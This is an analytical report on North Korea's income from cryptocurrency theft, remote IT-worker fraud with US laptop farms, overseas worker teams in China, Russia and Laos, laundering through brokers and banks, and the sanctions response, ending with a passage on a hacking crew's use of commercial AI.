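The Straits Times put the whole theft at about a sixth of North Korea's estimated gross domestic product, which implies an economy of around $38 billion. NZ Herald's *North Korea steals $2.6b as it pulls off world's biggest ever heist* used an estimate of $28 billion the year before, which would make the share more than a fifth. Both fractions are imprecise because outsiders have to guess at the size of the economy.

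Both also use the gross sum. The roughly $3.5 billion that nobody froze equals 9 to 13 per cent of North Korea's annual output before the launderers take their share, which is still a very large share. The comparison with GDP may understate the money's value to the government, because the leadership can spend stolen funds as foreign currency however it likes, and most of what North Koreans produce cannot buy anything abroad.

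Weapons spending is harder to compare because the state keeps the real cost secret. *North Korean hackers steal record $1.5 billion in single crypto hack* (Lyngaas, 2025) recalls that a White House official said in 2023 that digital thefts had funded about half of the missile programme. The Chainalysis totals in NDTV Profit imply that North Korea stole about $3.4 billion before 2024, or around half a billion dollars a year since 2017. If that paid for half of the missile programme, the programme cost no more than about $1 billion a year on average. This estimate is crude because it rests on one official's remark, and costs have probably risen since. But it suggests that cashing out even a third of the unfrozen Binance money could cover about a year of missile work, which is consistent with Redbord's remark that "they don't have to get a lot off".

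### Attribution and Pyongyang's denial

As usual, the FBI's alert gave no evidence, so the public case rests mostly on the tracing firms. TRM said it had high confidence in the attribution, based partly on how the thieves prepared. They started well in advance, funded a wallet with small withdrawals from a mixer, and then used their collected approvals in a single burst. TRM saw the same pattern in the April 2026 theft from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service.

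"We don't know if it's North Korea," President Trump told reporters on the day of the FBI's announcement, according to the Associated Press's *North Korea Denies Involvement in Binance Hack and Criticizes FBI Probe* (2026). He added that investigators might still establish that it was. Three weeks later, the Justice Department blamed North Korean hackers in its forfeiture claim, so his remark now carries little weight as evidence.

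Like the Bybit theft, this one involved a false job offer, a malicious coding test and long preparation for a very short attack. At Bybit, the hackers entered through a supplier and tricked people into signing away one cold wallet. At Binance, they broke into the exchange itself and had its own servers sign withdrawals from hot wallets on ten blockchains, so they did not need to trick anyone into signing. They also laundered the early proceeds through large trades with market makers and lending services, whereas the Bybit thieves had relied heavily on bridges. It is still unclear exactly how the hackers' program got the signing systems to sign the withdrawals. It is also unknown whether the same people carried out both thefts, since the label TraderTraitor need not mean one fixed crew.

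State media published Kim Yo-jong's denial on 3 November. She called the FBI's announcement a "grave political provocation" and a violation of North Korea's sovereignty in cyberspace, and complained that Washington treated cybercrimes worldwide as if they were "our deeds". The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026) quotes a South Korean official who thought Pyongyang had raised the level of its response because the international fallout was growing.

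Her statement was milder than it first sounds, ending with the remark that North Korea had "issues to reconsider" instead of the usual threat of retaliation. Hong Min, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, told Korea JoongAng Daily that such reserved language suggested something was at stake, possibly contact with Washington. Trump had been asking for a meeting with Kim Jong Un, which may also explain his reluctance to blame Kim. On the day the denial appeared, however, North Korea announced that it had tested a new cluster warhead for its cruise missiles.

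## Laptop farms and remote IT workers in American companies

Remote IT work brings North Korea less money than cryptocurrency theft, but the income is probably steadier because it comes as wages from hundreds of companies. Many American employers will only send a laptop to a US address, so North Korean teams based in China, Russia and Southeast Asia pay people in the United States to receive the laptops. Courts have convicted several of these helpers, and their cases show most clearly how the scheme works.

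### The Wang case

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison. From about 2021 to October 2024, they and their partners used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million.

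Kejia Wang managed the American side. In 2023 he travelled twice to China to meet his partners, including a former classmate he knew was from North Korea. He supervised at least five other facilitators, people outside North Korea who supply the workers with identities, addresses, accounts or cash conversion. Together they kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The two Wangs also set up shell companies, with no staff or business, to make the workers seem to come from real American firms. Employers paid millions of dollars into the shell companies' accounts, and much of it went abroad.

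On top of the wages, employers lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other expenses. One of the Wangs' partners abroad also stole technical data, including files covered by US arms export rules, from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

The prosecution has so far reached only the participants in the United States. When the Justice Department announced the indictment in June 2025, it also named six Chinese and two Taiwanese defendants, all of whom were still at large when the judge sentenced the Wangs.

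### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman ran a larger operation from her home in Arizona. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington sentenced her to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She had helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies, using 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million for her and North Korea. The Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* gives the same total and a figure of more than 300 companies.

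Chapman labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity used with it. Agents seized more than 90 of them in October 2023. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received workers' wages in her own bank accounts and forged pay cheques in the names of the people whose identities the workers used. Much of the income appeared in US tax records under those people's names, although they had not earned it.

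Fortune (2025) reported shortly before the sentencing that she claimed to have helped the North Koreans unwittingly. She may not have known they were North Korean, but she pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, so she must have known that something was wrong.

Both schemes brought in roughly $50,000 to $55,000 per company. That is about half a year's pay for a programmer earning $100,000 a year, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months.

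### Persona, application and payment

The MSMT divides the scheme into three phases. In the first, the worker establishes a persona with a name, face, address and work history that will pass an employer's checks. He can invent these details, steal them, or borrow them from someone who agrees to help. Some workers buy freelance-website accounts that another person has already verified. Others buy identities from brokers. According to the Justice Department, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to a scheme that sold stolen American identities to foreign IT workers, including North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies.

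The worker then applies for remote jobs, preferably at companies that do few background checks, or bids for freelance projects. Finished projects make the next client less suspicious. In late 2024 one worker ran at least 12 personas in Europe and the United States and used some of them to vouch for others. According to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, if an employer wanted a video interview, an accomplice sometimes appeared on camera until the worker blamed a technical problem and moved the conversation to the phone or text chat.

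Some of the workers are good at their jobs, so their employers have little reason to ask who is doing the work. Developers from one North Korean team freelanced for an American software company for eight years, until November 2024. Another member of that team became a senior leader at an American start-up, where he could pass work on to other North Koreans.

In the payment phase, the wages go to a bank account, payment service or cryptocurrency wallet that does not reveal the worker's identity. The money then moves quickly to other people, often in China. The worker may need a different helper for payment than for the job itself, because the person who lends their name may not have a suitable account.

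### What the laptop farm adds

Freelancers can usually work on their own computers, but a company often ships a new employee a laptop and may check where it connects to the internet. A laptop farm is a home or office where a facilitator receives these laptops, keeps them running and sets them up so that workers can control them from abroad. The employer then sees the laptop connecting from the American town where it expects the employee to be.

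Matthew Knoot ran a small laptop farm in Nashville from July 2022 to August 2023. Companies sent him laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity had been stolen, and a North Korean in China did the work. Knoot and another facilitator, Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

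The Justice Department announced in June 2025 that investigators had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Prosecutors have charged more than 40 people over remote-worker schemes but have taken no action against the companies that hired the workers by mistake, according to *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, a guide by Fisch, Junck and colleagues from the law firm Skadden.

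Facilitators take a serious legal risk for a small part of the money. The table compares what workers earned in five cases with what the known facilitators received.

| Facilitators | Workers' earnings | Paid to the facilitators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| The two Wangs and four others | over $5 million | $696,000 | up to 14% |
| Phagnasay, Salazar and Travis, in Georgia | $1.28 million | $59,347 | 5% |
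| Prince | $943,069 | $89,000 | 9% |
| Knoot | over $250,000 | $15,100 | up to 6% |

Chapman's figure is the amount she charged the North Koreans (Fortune, 2025). The Wang group may have earned a larger share because it also ran shell companies and managed other hosts. Prince's share covers only him, although prosecutors charged two other facilitators in the same scheme. In every case North Korea got its American address cheaply, but long prison sentences like Chapman's may make it harder to recruit helpers at these prices.

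The companies in Knoot's case spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. These costs also exceeded the wages in Prince's case. The harm to employers is therefore greater than North Korea's earnings, even when the worker steals nothing.

### What a worker earns, and what the state earns

*Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, from the North Korea website 38 North, puts typical pay at $3,500 to $10,000 a month and attributes this range to the MSMT. The MSMT's own figures are higher, with an average of $10,000 a month for workers abroad and a monthly quota of $10,000 or more. The $3,500 was the lowest target that one manager in Russia set for his team, and his highest was $100,000.

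The $10,000 average comes from press reports. Payment records for accounts linked to one team in Laos suggest that it earned about $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or $75,000 a month. The MSMT names seven people connected to the team. If they were the whole team, they averaged almost $11,000 each a month, and if there were more members, the average was lower. This suggests that $10,000 is plausible for a good team but may be too high for the whole workforce.

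The workers keep very little of what they earn. They generally owe half to the organisation that sent them, and they also pay the government, their superiors and their partners. The MSMT found that some keep only 5 to 10 per cent.

The MSMT estimates that IT workers earned North Korea $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The UN's estimate was $250 million to $600 million a year, according to Fisch and colleagues. One can also make a rough estimate from the number of workers and their pay. For example, 2,000 workers who each earn $10,000 a month would bring in $240 million a year.

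The number of workers is even less certain than their pay. The MSMT's estimates for each country in early 2025 add up to 1,600 to 3,100 people, including those who work from inside North Korea. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. The table shows how much the yearly total depends on these assumptions.

| Number of workers | At $3,500 a month | At $10,000 a month |
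|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (MSMT, low) | $67 million | $192 million |
| 3,000 (near the MSMT's high and the UN's low) | $126 million | $360 million |
| 10,000 (UN, high) | $420 million | $1.2 billion |

The highest total is almost 18 times the lowest because it is the number of workers multiplied by their pay, and estimates of the first vary about sixfold and of the second nearly threefold.

The MSMT's revenue estimate is also hard to reconcile with its own count of workers. For 1,600 workers to earn $350 million, or 3,100 to earn $800 million, each would have to make about $18,000 to $22,000 a month, around twice the average it reports. The same calculation with the UN's figures gives $5,000 to $7,000. The MSMT calls its count conservative, and a few people with several well-paid jobs could raise the average. There may also have been more workers in 2024 than in early 2025, since China sent groups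 home during 2024. Still, the MSMT does not explain how it calculated the revenue, and the lower end of its range is more plausible than the upper end.

### When workers steal or extort

An IT worker at a cryptocurrency company may eventually get access to its money. Prosecutors allege that this happened at two companies, in a Georgia indictment that the Justice Department made public in June 2025. A blockchain company in Atlanta hired one North Korean in December 2020. A Serbian company hired his colleague the following May and later hired a third member of their team on the colleague's recommendation. In early 2022, after the first two men had gained their employers' trust, one allegedly took about $175,000 and the other about $740,000. Earning $740,000 in wages at $10,000 a month would take more than six years.

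The thieves behind the $62.5 million Munchables theft of March 2024 had also joined the game's development team and altered its smart contracts in advance. Within two minutes of the main theft, they started trying to move the coins to other blockchains, which the MSMT considers a sign of improvisation. Half an hour after the main theft, they took another 73 ether. They returned the money after talking to the blockchain's creator.

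The MSMT leaves Munchables off its list of thefts in 2024, presumably because the thieves returned the money. Including it would raise the total that the MSMT attributes to IT workers that year from $23 million to about $85 million, so a single well-placed insider can make a large difference to the total.

Workers who extort their employers tend to do so when the job ends. Those who lost a job used to offer the company references for their other personas, hoping to be rehired. Since late October 2024, Mandiant has seen more of them threaten to publish their former employer's data or give it to a competitor. The MSMT suggests that these workers may have thought the company had discovered who they were and would not rehire them. According to Fisch and colleagues, the FBI has warned that some workers carried out such threats and published companies' code.

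A worker who steals from or extorts his employer while still employed would probably lose a regular income and expose the persona he used. These crimes make more sense when he can take far more than he would earn, or when he has already lost the job. This would explain why most of the known income comes from wages, although companies may also be reluctant to report extortion.

### One programme or two businesses

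Analysts disagree about whether the IT workers belong to the hacking programme. The MSMT describes them as part of it, because nearly all the workers and hackers answer to bodies under UN sanctions and the two groups increasingly share methods and goals. It cites a North Korean animation team in China that was in contact with known hackers and used many of the same facilitators. It also links the director of an IT company in Dandong, China, to the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

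38 North argues that the MSMT conflates IT workers and hackers, who are related but sometimes distinct groups. 38 North sees IT work as a persistent business with its own finances and organisation, and says the MSMT never makes clear whether the workers' main job is to earn money or whether they routinely cooperate with hackers. It cites Munchables as an example because the laundering was poorer than one would expect from a professional hacking unit.

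Munchables is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the blockchain's transfer limits would have slowed any launderer. Two years earlier, according to the Georgia indictment, IT workers passed smaller sums through a mixer and into accounts their teammates controlled. At least some IT workers could therefore launder money, though perhaps not $62.5 million.

The income figures support 38 North's account better. The thefts that the MSMT attributes to IT workers in 2024 come to less than 7 per cent of even its lowest estimate of their total earnings, which suggests that theft was not their main purpose.

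But it is not always clear who carried out a theft. The MSMT attributes the $55 million theft from the exchange BTCTurk to TraderTraitor in its list for 2024, but elsewhere it cites a private firm that attributes the theft to IT workers. One of these attributions may be wrong, or a worker may have helped the hackers get in. If such help is common, counting thefts by group would understate how much the IT workers contribute to hacking.

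The two groups probably share superiors, helpers and sometimes people, but do mostly different work. The distinction hardly matters for sanctions, because money from either group can reach the same sanctioned organizations. It matters more when governments decide what to disrupt. Closing laptop farms directly reduces the wages IT workers bring in, but it would do little to stop a group like TraderTraitor, which breaks into companies by offering their employees fake jobs.

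### Tasks that need a person or a body

Most of the work is done on a computer, so a worker can apply for jobs, program, answer messages and move money from anywhere. CSIS describes North Korean workers using AI to write CVs and cover letters and to fake video and audio in interviews, so software can now do part of the deception.

The schemes may also need a real person, not necessarily an American, to lend an identity, pass a payment company's checks or appear on camera. Ukrainian facilitators, for example, lent their identities to North Koreans in Laos and gave them remote access to computers in Ukraine, which hid the workers' location.

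Some tasks require someone to be physically present in the right country, such as accepting the laptop, plugging it in and restarting it if it stops working. In the Georgia laptop-farm case, Jason Salazar and Alexander Travis, then an active-duty soldier, took drug tests in person for workers abroad, according to the Justice Department. Employers can add more tasks of this kind. After an attempted infiltration in 2024, one security company began checking employees' fingerprints and requiring photo identification when they collected a laptop.

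A few facilitators can do these tasks for many workers. Chapman's house held more than 90 laptops. This keeps labour costs low but makes the operation fragile, because searching one house can end dozens of jobs. If an AI agent did most of the programming, one worker could hold more jobs at once but would still need an address where employers could send laptops. Freelance work would be easier to expand because it often requires no company laptop, though North Korea would still need enough verified accounts to get the jobs.

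## North Korean teams based in China, Russia and Southeast Asia

The workers who used company laptops in Arizona and Nashville usually connected from China. North Korea sends most of its known overseas IT workers there, and the brokers who turn stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money mostly work there too. Smaller teams live in Russia, Laos and a few other countries. North Korea provides the skilled people, but they rely on foreign networks, helpers and banks to get work and receive money.

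### Eight host countries

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found IT-worker teams in eight countries during 2024 and 2025. The table gives its estimates for early 2025.

| Country | IT workers |
|---|---|
| China | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Russia | 150 to 300 |
| Laos | 20 to 40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5 to 15 |
| Guinea | 5 to 10 |
| Nigeria | fewer than 10 |
| Tanzania | fewer than 10 |
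| Cambodia | unknown |
| *North Korea itself, for comparison* | 450 to 1,200 |

About four-fifths of the IT workers abroad are in China. The total was probably higher a few years ago, since one MSMT member state thinks North Korea may have had 3,000 IT workers overseas and 1,000 at home in 2021. But a member state reports that North Korea keeps sending more teams abroad. Both can be true only if the teams have become much smaller, so the trend is uncertain.

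### Why the teams work abroad

The MSMT thinks that an IT worker in North Korea may earn about as much as one abroad, so higher pay is probably not why teams are based abroad. But it also thinks that the income of a worker at home is easier to disrupt. A team abroad has more reliable internet access and can deal directly with local helpers and banks, while a team at home relies more heavily on foreign facilitators to find work and send the money back.

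Tue Luu, a researcher at the security company LevelBlue, similarly says in The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026) that China offers better internet infrastructure, and that workers there can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through it. This does not always hide them. LevelBlue described a worker whom a company hired on 15 August 2025 and dismissed ten days later, after repeated logins from China.

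Teams abroad can also borrow a local person's name and bank account, and a front company gives their members an ordinary reason to be in the country. Access to hardware is probably a smaller advantage, although a team in a Chinese city can presumably buy computers that sanctions make hard to get in North Korea. Some teams also buy equipment for the state. Workers for Ryugyong Technology Company, which has teams in China and Russia, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and tried to buy drone parts in China or ship them through it.

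North Korea is trying to make these postings less necessary. According to the MSMT, it is expanding its capacity to house IT workers in Pyongyang and in two cities near the Chinese border, Sinuiju and Rason. China Unicom, the Russian company TransTeleKom and a Hong Kong provider have worked on improving its internet connections. But the estimates do not yet show more people working inside the country, and those who do still reach their clients through foreign networks.

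### Fifteen people in a clothing factory

Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company has 15 members in the Chinese border region of Dandong. They live in the dormitory of a clothing factory owned by a Chinese citizen of Korean ethnicity. The company answers to Office 39, which manages money for North Korea's leadership.

The MSMT reports that Kyonghung's workers build gambling websites in teams of four. They pose as cheap freelance developers, usually Chinese, by putting their own photographs on images of real people's identity cards. Clients pay into bank accounts borrowed from Chinese citizens or into PayPal accounts under false names. The workers have also copied users' personal data from the sites they built and sold it.

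Kyonghung typically charges $5,000 to build a site and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. At those prices, a team of four would have to maintain 8 to 20 sites to earn $10,000 a month per person, the usual minimum quota for an IT worker. That may explain why the workers also sell data. Much of their revenue goes to the parent company in North Korea every month.

Unlike the operations in the American cases, Kyonghung needs no laptop farm and may have few American clients. It could keep working from the factory dormitory even if American prosecutors shut down every laptop farm in the United States. The Chinese authorities could close the operation much more easily than American prosecutors could.

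### Delegations in Russia

Russia hosts more IT-worker delegations than any country except China, and some work under formal contracts. A bureau of North Korea's defence ministry agreed to send 25 IT workers to LLC Renova, a company in Vladivostok, for ten years from early 2025. The contract provided for an average salary of at least $1,200 a month and Russian bank accounts for the workers.

That salary is about an eighth of the usual quota and a third of the lowest target known for a team in Russia. The MSMT does not explain the gap. Renova may pay the North Korean side more than the contract says, or the job may mainly provide visas and bank accounts while the workers earn most of their money from clients elsewhere.

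Many of the new arrivals were to enter on student visas. One Russian educational organisation sponsored visas for hundreds of North Koreans in 2024, including IT workers who answer to an arms-trading company under UN sanctions. In early 2025 Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean workers of all kinds, and the MSMT thought 350 to 1,800 of them might be IT workers. The individual contracts it lists cover only about 400 workers, so the lower end of that range has better support.

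North Korea also seems to have fallen short of the larger plan. In its September 2026 report, the MSMT estimates that Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean workers in total at the end of 2025. The two countries' contracts record their plans and are a poor guide to how many workers have arrived.

### Two delegations in Laos

The teams in Laos are small. According to the MSMT, Chonsurim, a front company for the same part of the defence ministry, has run a team there since at least 2021. At least eight people worked from an apartment complex in the capital, Vientiane, as recently as August 2024. Experienced members taught new arrivals technical skills and English before going home, so the state could replace people without losing the team's clients.

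The workers had mixed results. One used a Ukrainian identity to freelance for a European manufacturer and probably earned more than €200,000 in about a year. Another lost a job at an American cryptocurrency company after missing deadlines. In late 2024 several members helped develop a cryptocurrency intended to defraud investors, but the project failed.

The Sangsin delegation answers to a weapons research body under UN sanctions. Many of its members came to Laos in mid-2019, almost certainly for a joint venture with a Laotian company. The Security Council had banned such ventures in 2017, and the deadline for sending North Korean workers home was months away. One member, Choe Kum Song, posed as a woman from the Gulf in 2023 to draw people into a cryptocurrency investment scam. In June 2024, he worked for at least three American companies.

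Payment records suggest that Sangsin, a team in Laos, earned $75,000 a month from March 2023 to June 2024. It earned more than $2.5 million over the five years to mid-2024, which implies only about $30,000 a month before March 2023. The team may have needed several years to build up the accounts, references and regular clients that bring in good money.

In late 2024 some members of the delegation moved from Laos to China. The MSMT says they were almost certainly on their way back to North Korea. After five years abroad, they may have finished their posting. Another team, Umnal, moved its base from Laos to Vladivostok, where it started work in late 2023. These teams can evidently cross several borders without any government along the way stopping them.

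### How the state controls people it sends out

The state relies on several controls to stop IT workers abroad from leaving, which their internet access, foreign contacts and marketable skills would seem to make easy. Each team has a manager who must make sure its members meet their quotas. In October 2026 the US Treasury described one such manager in Russia, Kim Ki Hyok, as responsible for both monitoring his delegation and meeting its financial targets, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. The Ministry of State Security, North Korea's secret police, works to deter defections and reinforce official ideology among overseas workers, including some IT teams.

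The state also controls overseas workers through their pay. The MSMT found that the government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages and sometimes demands more than they earn, which leaves them in debt to the state. Keeping so little makes it hard for workers to save enough to escape.

The strongest control on workers is probably the threat to their families at home. Workers who defect risk reprisals against their relatives, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 100,000 NK workers sent abroad* (2026), which summarised the September report. Global Rights Compliance, a human rights organisation, interviewed 21 North Koreans working on building sites in three Russian cities. It found that North Korea selects workers more for likely obedience than for ability, preferring people with a spouse, children or elderly parents who would suffer for any disobedience. Al Jazeera's *North Korea’s Forced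 Labour Reaches Europe* (2026) reported that these construction workers had their passports confiscated and worked 12 to 16 hours a day, up to 364 days a year, for about $800 a month before deductions.

Those interviews cover construction workers, so they are only indirect evidence about programmers. The state can't choose IT workers for obedience alone, because a programmer without skills earns nothing. It also can't cut them off from foreigners, since they write to foreign clients all day. It presumably relies more on the minder in the room and the family in Pyongyang to control them. An AI agent has no family or passport, so a state that replaced some programmers with agents would need other ways to control the agents.

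### The wider labour programme

IT workers are a small part of North Korea's overseas labour programme. In September 2026 the MSMT estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries and had earned the state $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These figures cover all overseas labour, including people who assemble military drones in Russian factories. The MSMT had earlier counted 1,000 to 2,000 IT workers, which would be about 1 to 6 per cent of all the workers abroad.

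Their share of the money must be far larger. The MSMT puts average wages in Russia at $7,500 a year and says workers in China may earn much less, but its lower estimates, $450 million from 35,600 people, imply more than $12,000 each. The total therefore probably includes IT workers and perhaps other well-paid groups. Adding it to the separate estimate that IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024 could count much of the same income twice.

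### From stablecoins to yuan

After a theft, the hackers or their launderers swap the coins many times on the blockchain, as they did with the Bybit money. They usually end up with Tether's dollar stablecoin, which they send to an over-the-counter broker, most often in China. The broker keeps a cut and pays the rest from separate funds, often in yuan, into a bank account that the North Koreans control through a UnionPay card, the standard Chinese bank card. The blockchain shows the coins reaching the broker, but the payment appears only in the bank's private records.

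Some of these accounts belong to Chinese citizens who lend their names, while others are North Korean accounts under Chinese identities. Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean banker in Shenyang, handled nearly $4 million in card payments in late 2023, including money for an IT worker. According to the MSMT, he has used cards from at least 15 Chinese banks. The team separately lists 18 banks that North Koreans and their proxies use. Together, the two lists include 19 banks, among them China's largest state banks.

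This does not show that the banks knew. The MSMT says it does not assign blame to particular companies, and a clerk who checks an account in a real Chinese citizen's name may find nothing wrong. But once a government passes on the name, card number and transactions, as MSMT members say they did for several of these people, the bank no longer has to find the customer on its own.

The Bybit theft was too large for the usual brokers. By April 2025, the MSMT had traced more than $100 million of the stolen money to a broker in Hong Kong. It also traced at least $60 million in stolen cryptocurrency, some of it from Bybit, to a broker in Russia. These sums together equal about a tenth of what Bybit lost, so most of the buyers remain unidentified.

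Stolen funds also went to Cambodia, where the payment company Huione Pay received at least $37.6 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft and three earlier ones. A North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau met regularly with at least one Huione Pay official, and the US Treasury says that company officials knew of his connection to North Korea. After three MSMT states complained in late 2024, Cambodia's central bank declined to renew the company's payments licence, but the company kept operating. In October 2025 the United States cut off its parent, Huione Group, from the American financial system.

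North Korea has begun trying to spend cryptocurrency directly, which would reduce its need for brokers. One of its agents planned to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million in Tether's stablecoin, and another official sold military radios and radar to a customer in Laos who paid partly in it. A stablecoin is easier to send across a border than cash, but Tether can freeze its coins, as it did after the Binance theft. Most of what North Korea wants to buy also still comes from people who expect ordinary money.

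### What the UN requires and how host states respond

The Security Council adopted Resolution 2375 in September 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. It forbids governments to give North Koreans work permits unless a Council committee approves in advance, and it bans joint ventures with North Korean entities. Resolution 2397, adopted that December after a long-range missile test, required every country to send home all North Koreans earning income there by December 2019, along with the officials who watch over them. It exempts people who are also citizens of the host country and those whom national or international law protects from return, such as refugees.

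China and Russia voted for both resolutions. Earning an income in the host state is enough for them to apply, and the state does not have to prove that the worker used a false identity or stole anything. However, the repatriation rule does not cover someone who does the same job from Pyongyang. The MSMT considers that work a violation too, and other measures, notably the asset freeze on the bodies that employ the workers, would apply to the money.

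In 2024 an MSMT member gave China details of four IT-worker organisations. Since 2023 members have also sent it brokers' names, bank accounts and transactions. China did not indicate that it acted on this information. Yet in 2024 it repeatedly sent home groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers. It may have acted for its own reasons and not wanted to credit the governments that complained.

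Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) says the Russian government created the student-visa scheme to disguise workers. Simple neglect is therefore unlikely to explain the workers' presence in Russia. The evidence on Laos mainly shows that teams lived there for years and came and went freely.

North Korea argues that its dealings with other countries are a legitimate exercise of treaty rights and no business of third parties, The Korea Times reported in September 2026. This is a weak defence for the host states, because UN members' obligations under the Charter take priority over their obligations under other treaties. Pyongyang denies the allegations about the IT schemes and calls them attempts to "tarnish" its image, according to The Straits Times' *Australia sanctions North Koreans over ‘fraudulent’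 IT work, cybercrime*.

### The sanctions of October 2026

Western governments imposed three rounds of sanctions in one month. On 12 October the European Union listed three people and four entities for helping North Korea evade sanctions or develop weapons, and ten other European countries adopted the same measures, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026). On 23 October Australia listed the bankers Yu Pu Ung and Sim Hyon Sop and two IT companies. All four were already under US sanctions, according to iTnews' *Australia sanctions North Korean IT worker bosses and financiers*.

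The US sanctions of 28 October focused on Russia. They covered ten people and one organisation, the First Financial and Technical Development Center, which North Korea controls. Six of the centre's IT workers had earned more than $750,000 since 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). If all six worked for the whole period, that is about $5,700 each a month, well below the supposed average of $10,000. The Treasury also named two Russians who converted money. One, Vitold Obertas, allegedly converted about $2 million in cryptocurrency for Amnokgang, a North Korean company already under US sanctions, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency*.

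Such sanctions freeze property in the country that imposes them and bar its people and companies from dealing with those listed, but they do not require a bank in Shenyang or Vladivostok to close an account. The United States sanctioned Sim in April 2023, but he was still arranging transactions from China in 2024. It sanctioned Yu in March 2024, and he was helping an IT company launder its earnings in January 2025. An Australian listing is unlikely to stop either man, since the American one did not.

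Sanctions have more effect on companies that need access to Western markets. The MSMT reports that Western payment platforms have closed workers' accounts and held up their wages, which is one reason more workers now want cryptocurrency. These disruptions take up North Korea's time and add fees, but cryptocurrency payments are harder to block.

It is too early to tell what effect the October measures have had, and Pyongyang says they will have none. Its foreign ministry said that sanctions were "doomed to go bankrupt", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

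Repatriations have also had limited effect. China temporarily sent home 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. The MSMT expects the number in China to grow. These figures cover all workers, so the number of IT workers could have followed a different trend.

### How much the host states could close

China and Russia together host more than nine-tenths of the known overseas IT workers, so they could remove most of them by fully enforcing the resolutions. Even then, many would presumably keep working from North Korea, where the state has been preparing buildings and connections for them. They might earn as much as before for a while, but they would depend more on foreign helpers, so each arrest or closed account would do more damage.

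Action against banks and brokers would probably hurt North Korea more, because it would affect stolen money as well as wages. A government can close an account faster than North Korea can find another person to lend a name. Launderers would shift some business to Russia, the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where they already have contacts. Moving a few million dollars in wages through those places is easy, but moving more than $2 billion from the Binance theft would be much harder without China's brokers and banks.

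China has its own reasons to act. In 2023 IT workers from one of the companies it was later warned about got work with a Chinese regional hospital network, putting patients' data at risk. In December 2024 TraderTraitor broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI. The MSMT, citing Newsweek, reports that in March 2025 China arrested a North Korean IT worker for allegedly stealing information about Chinese military technology. China can clearly find these workers when it wants to, but looking for those who rob only foreigners is a political choice, and the public evidence gives little reason to expect it soon.

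Deporting workers would be less effective for host governments if autonomous agents took over some of the programming, because an agent needs no visa or housing and cannot be sent back to North Korea. The agents would still need internet connections and people willing to convert their earnings into ordinary money, and North Korea relies mostly on other countries for both.

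## HexagonalRodent and other North Korean crews that use commercial AI

North Korean hackers and IT workers already use AI products that anyone can buy or download, mostly to write messages, code and false identities. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) gives the fullest account of one such crew, which steals from individual programmers. Hutchins, a security researcher, named it HexagonalRodent.

### A crew of perhaps 31 people

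HexagonalRodent targets cryptocurrency software developers. Its members pose as recruiters or advertise jobs at invented companies, then ask applicants to complete a coding test that contains malware. TraderTraitor probably used the same trick on the developer at Bybit's supplier. But HexagonalRodent usually steals only the passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on the applicant's own computer. Hutchins, who works for the security company Expel, saw no attempts to move from there into an employer's network.

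He is highly confident that the crew works for North Korea. He is somewhat less confident that it belongs to a larger cluster that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima, which includes fraudulent IT workers and other malware crews. He suspects that the members started as IT workers, although he found no sign that they still do that work.

Expel began investigating in October 2025, after the malware infected a customer's network. It found several web pages the crew used to run its operation, and the crew later accidentally exposed the database behind one of them. This page listed stolen wallets by team and team member but offered no way to spend the money. Each team had one login, and an administrator could see every team. Hutchins concluded that managers used the page to monitor their staff. The database contained six team numbers and 31 campaign numbers, so the crew had 31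 members if each campaign number belonged to one person.

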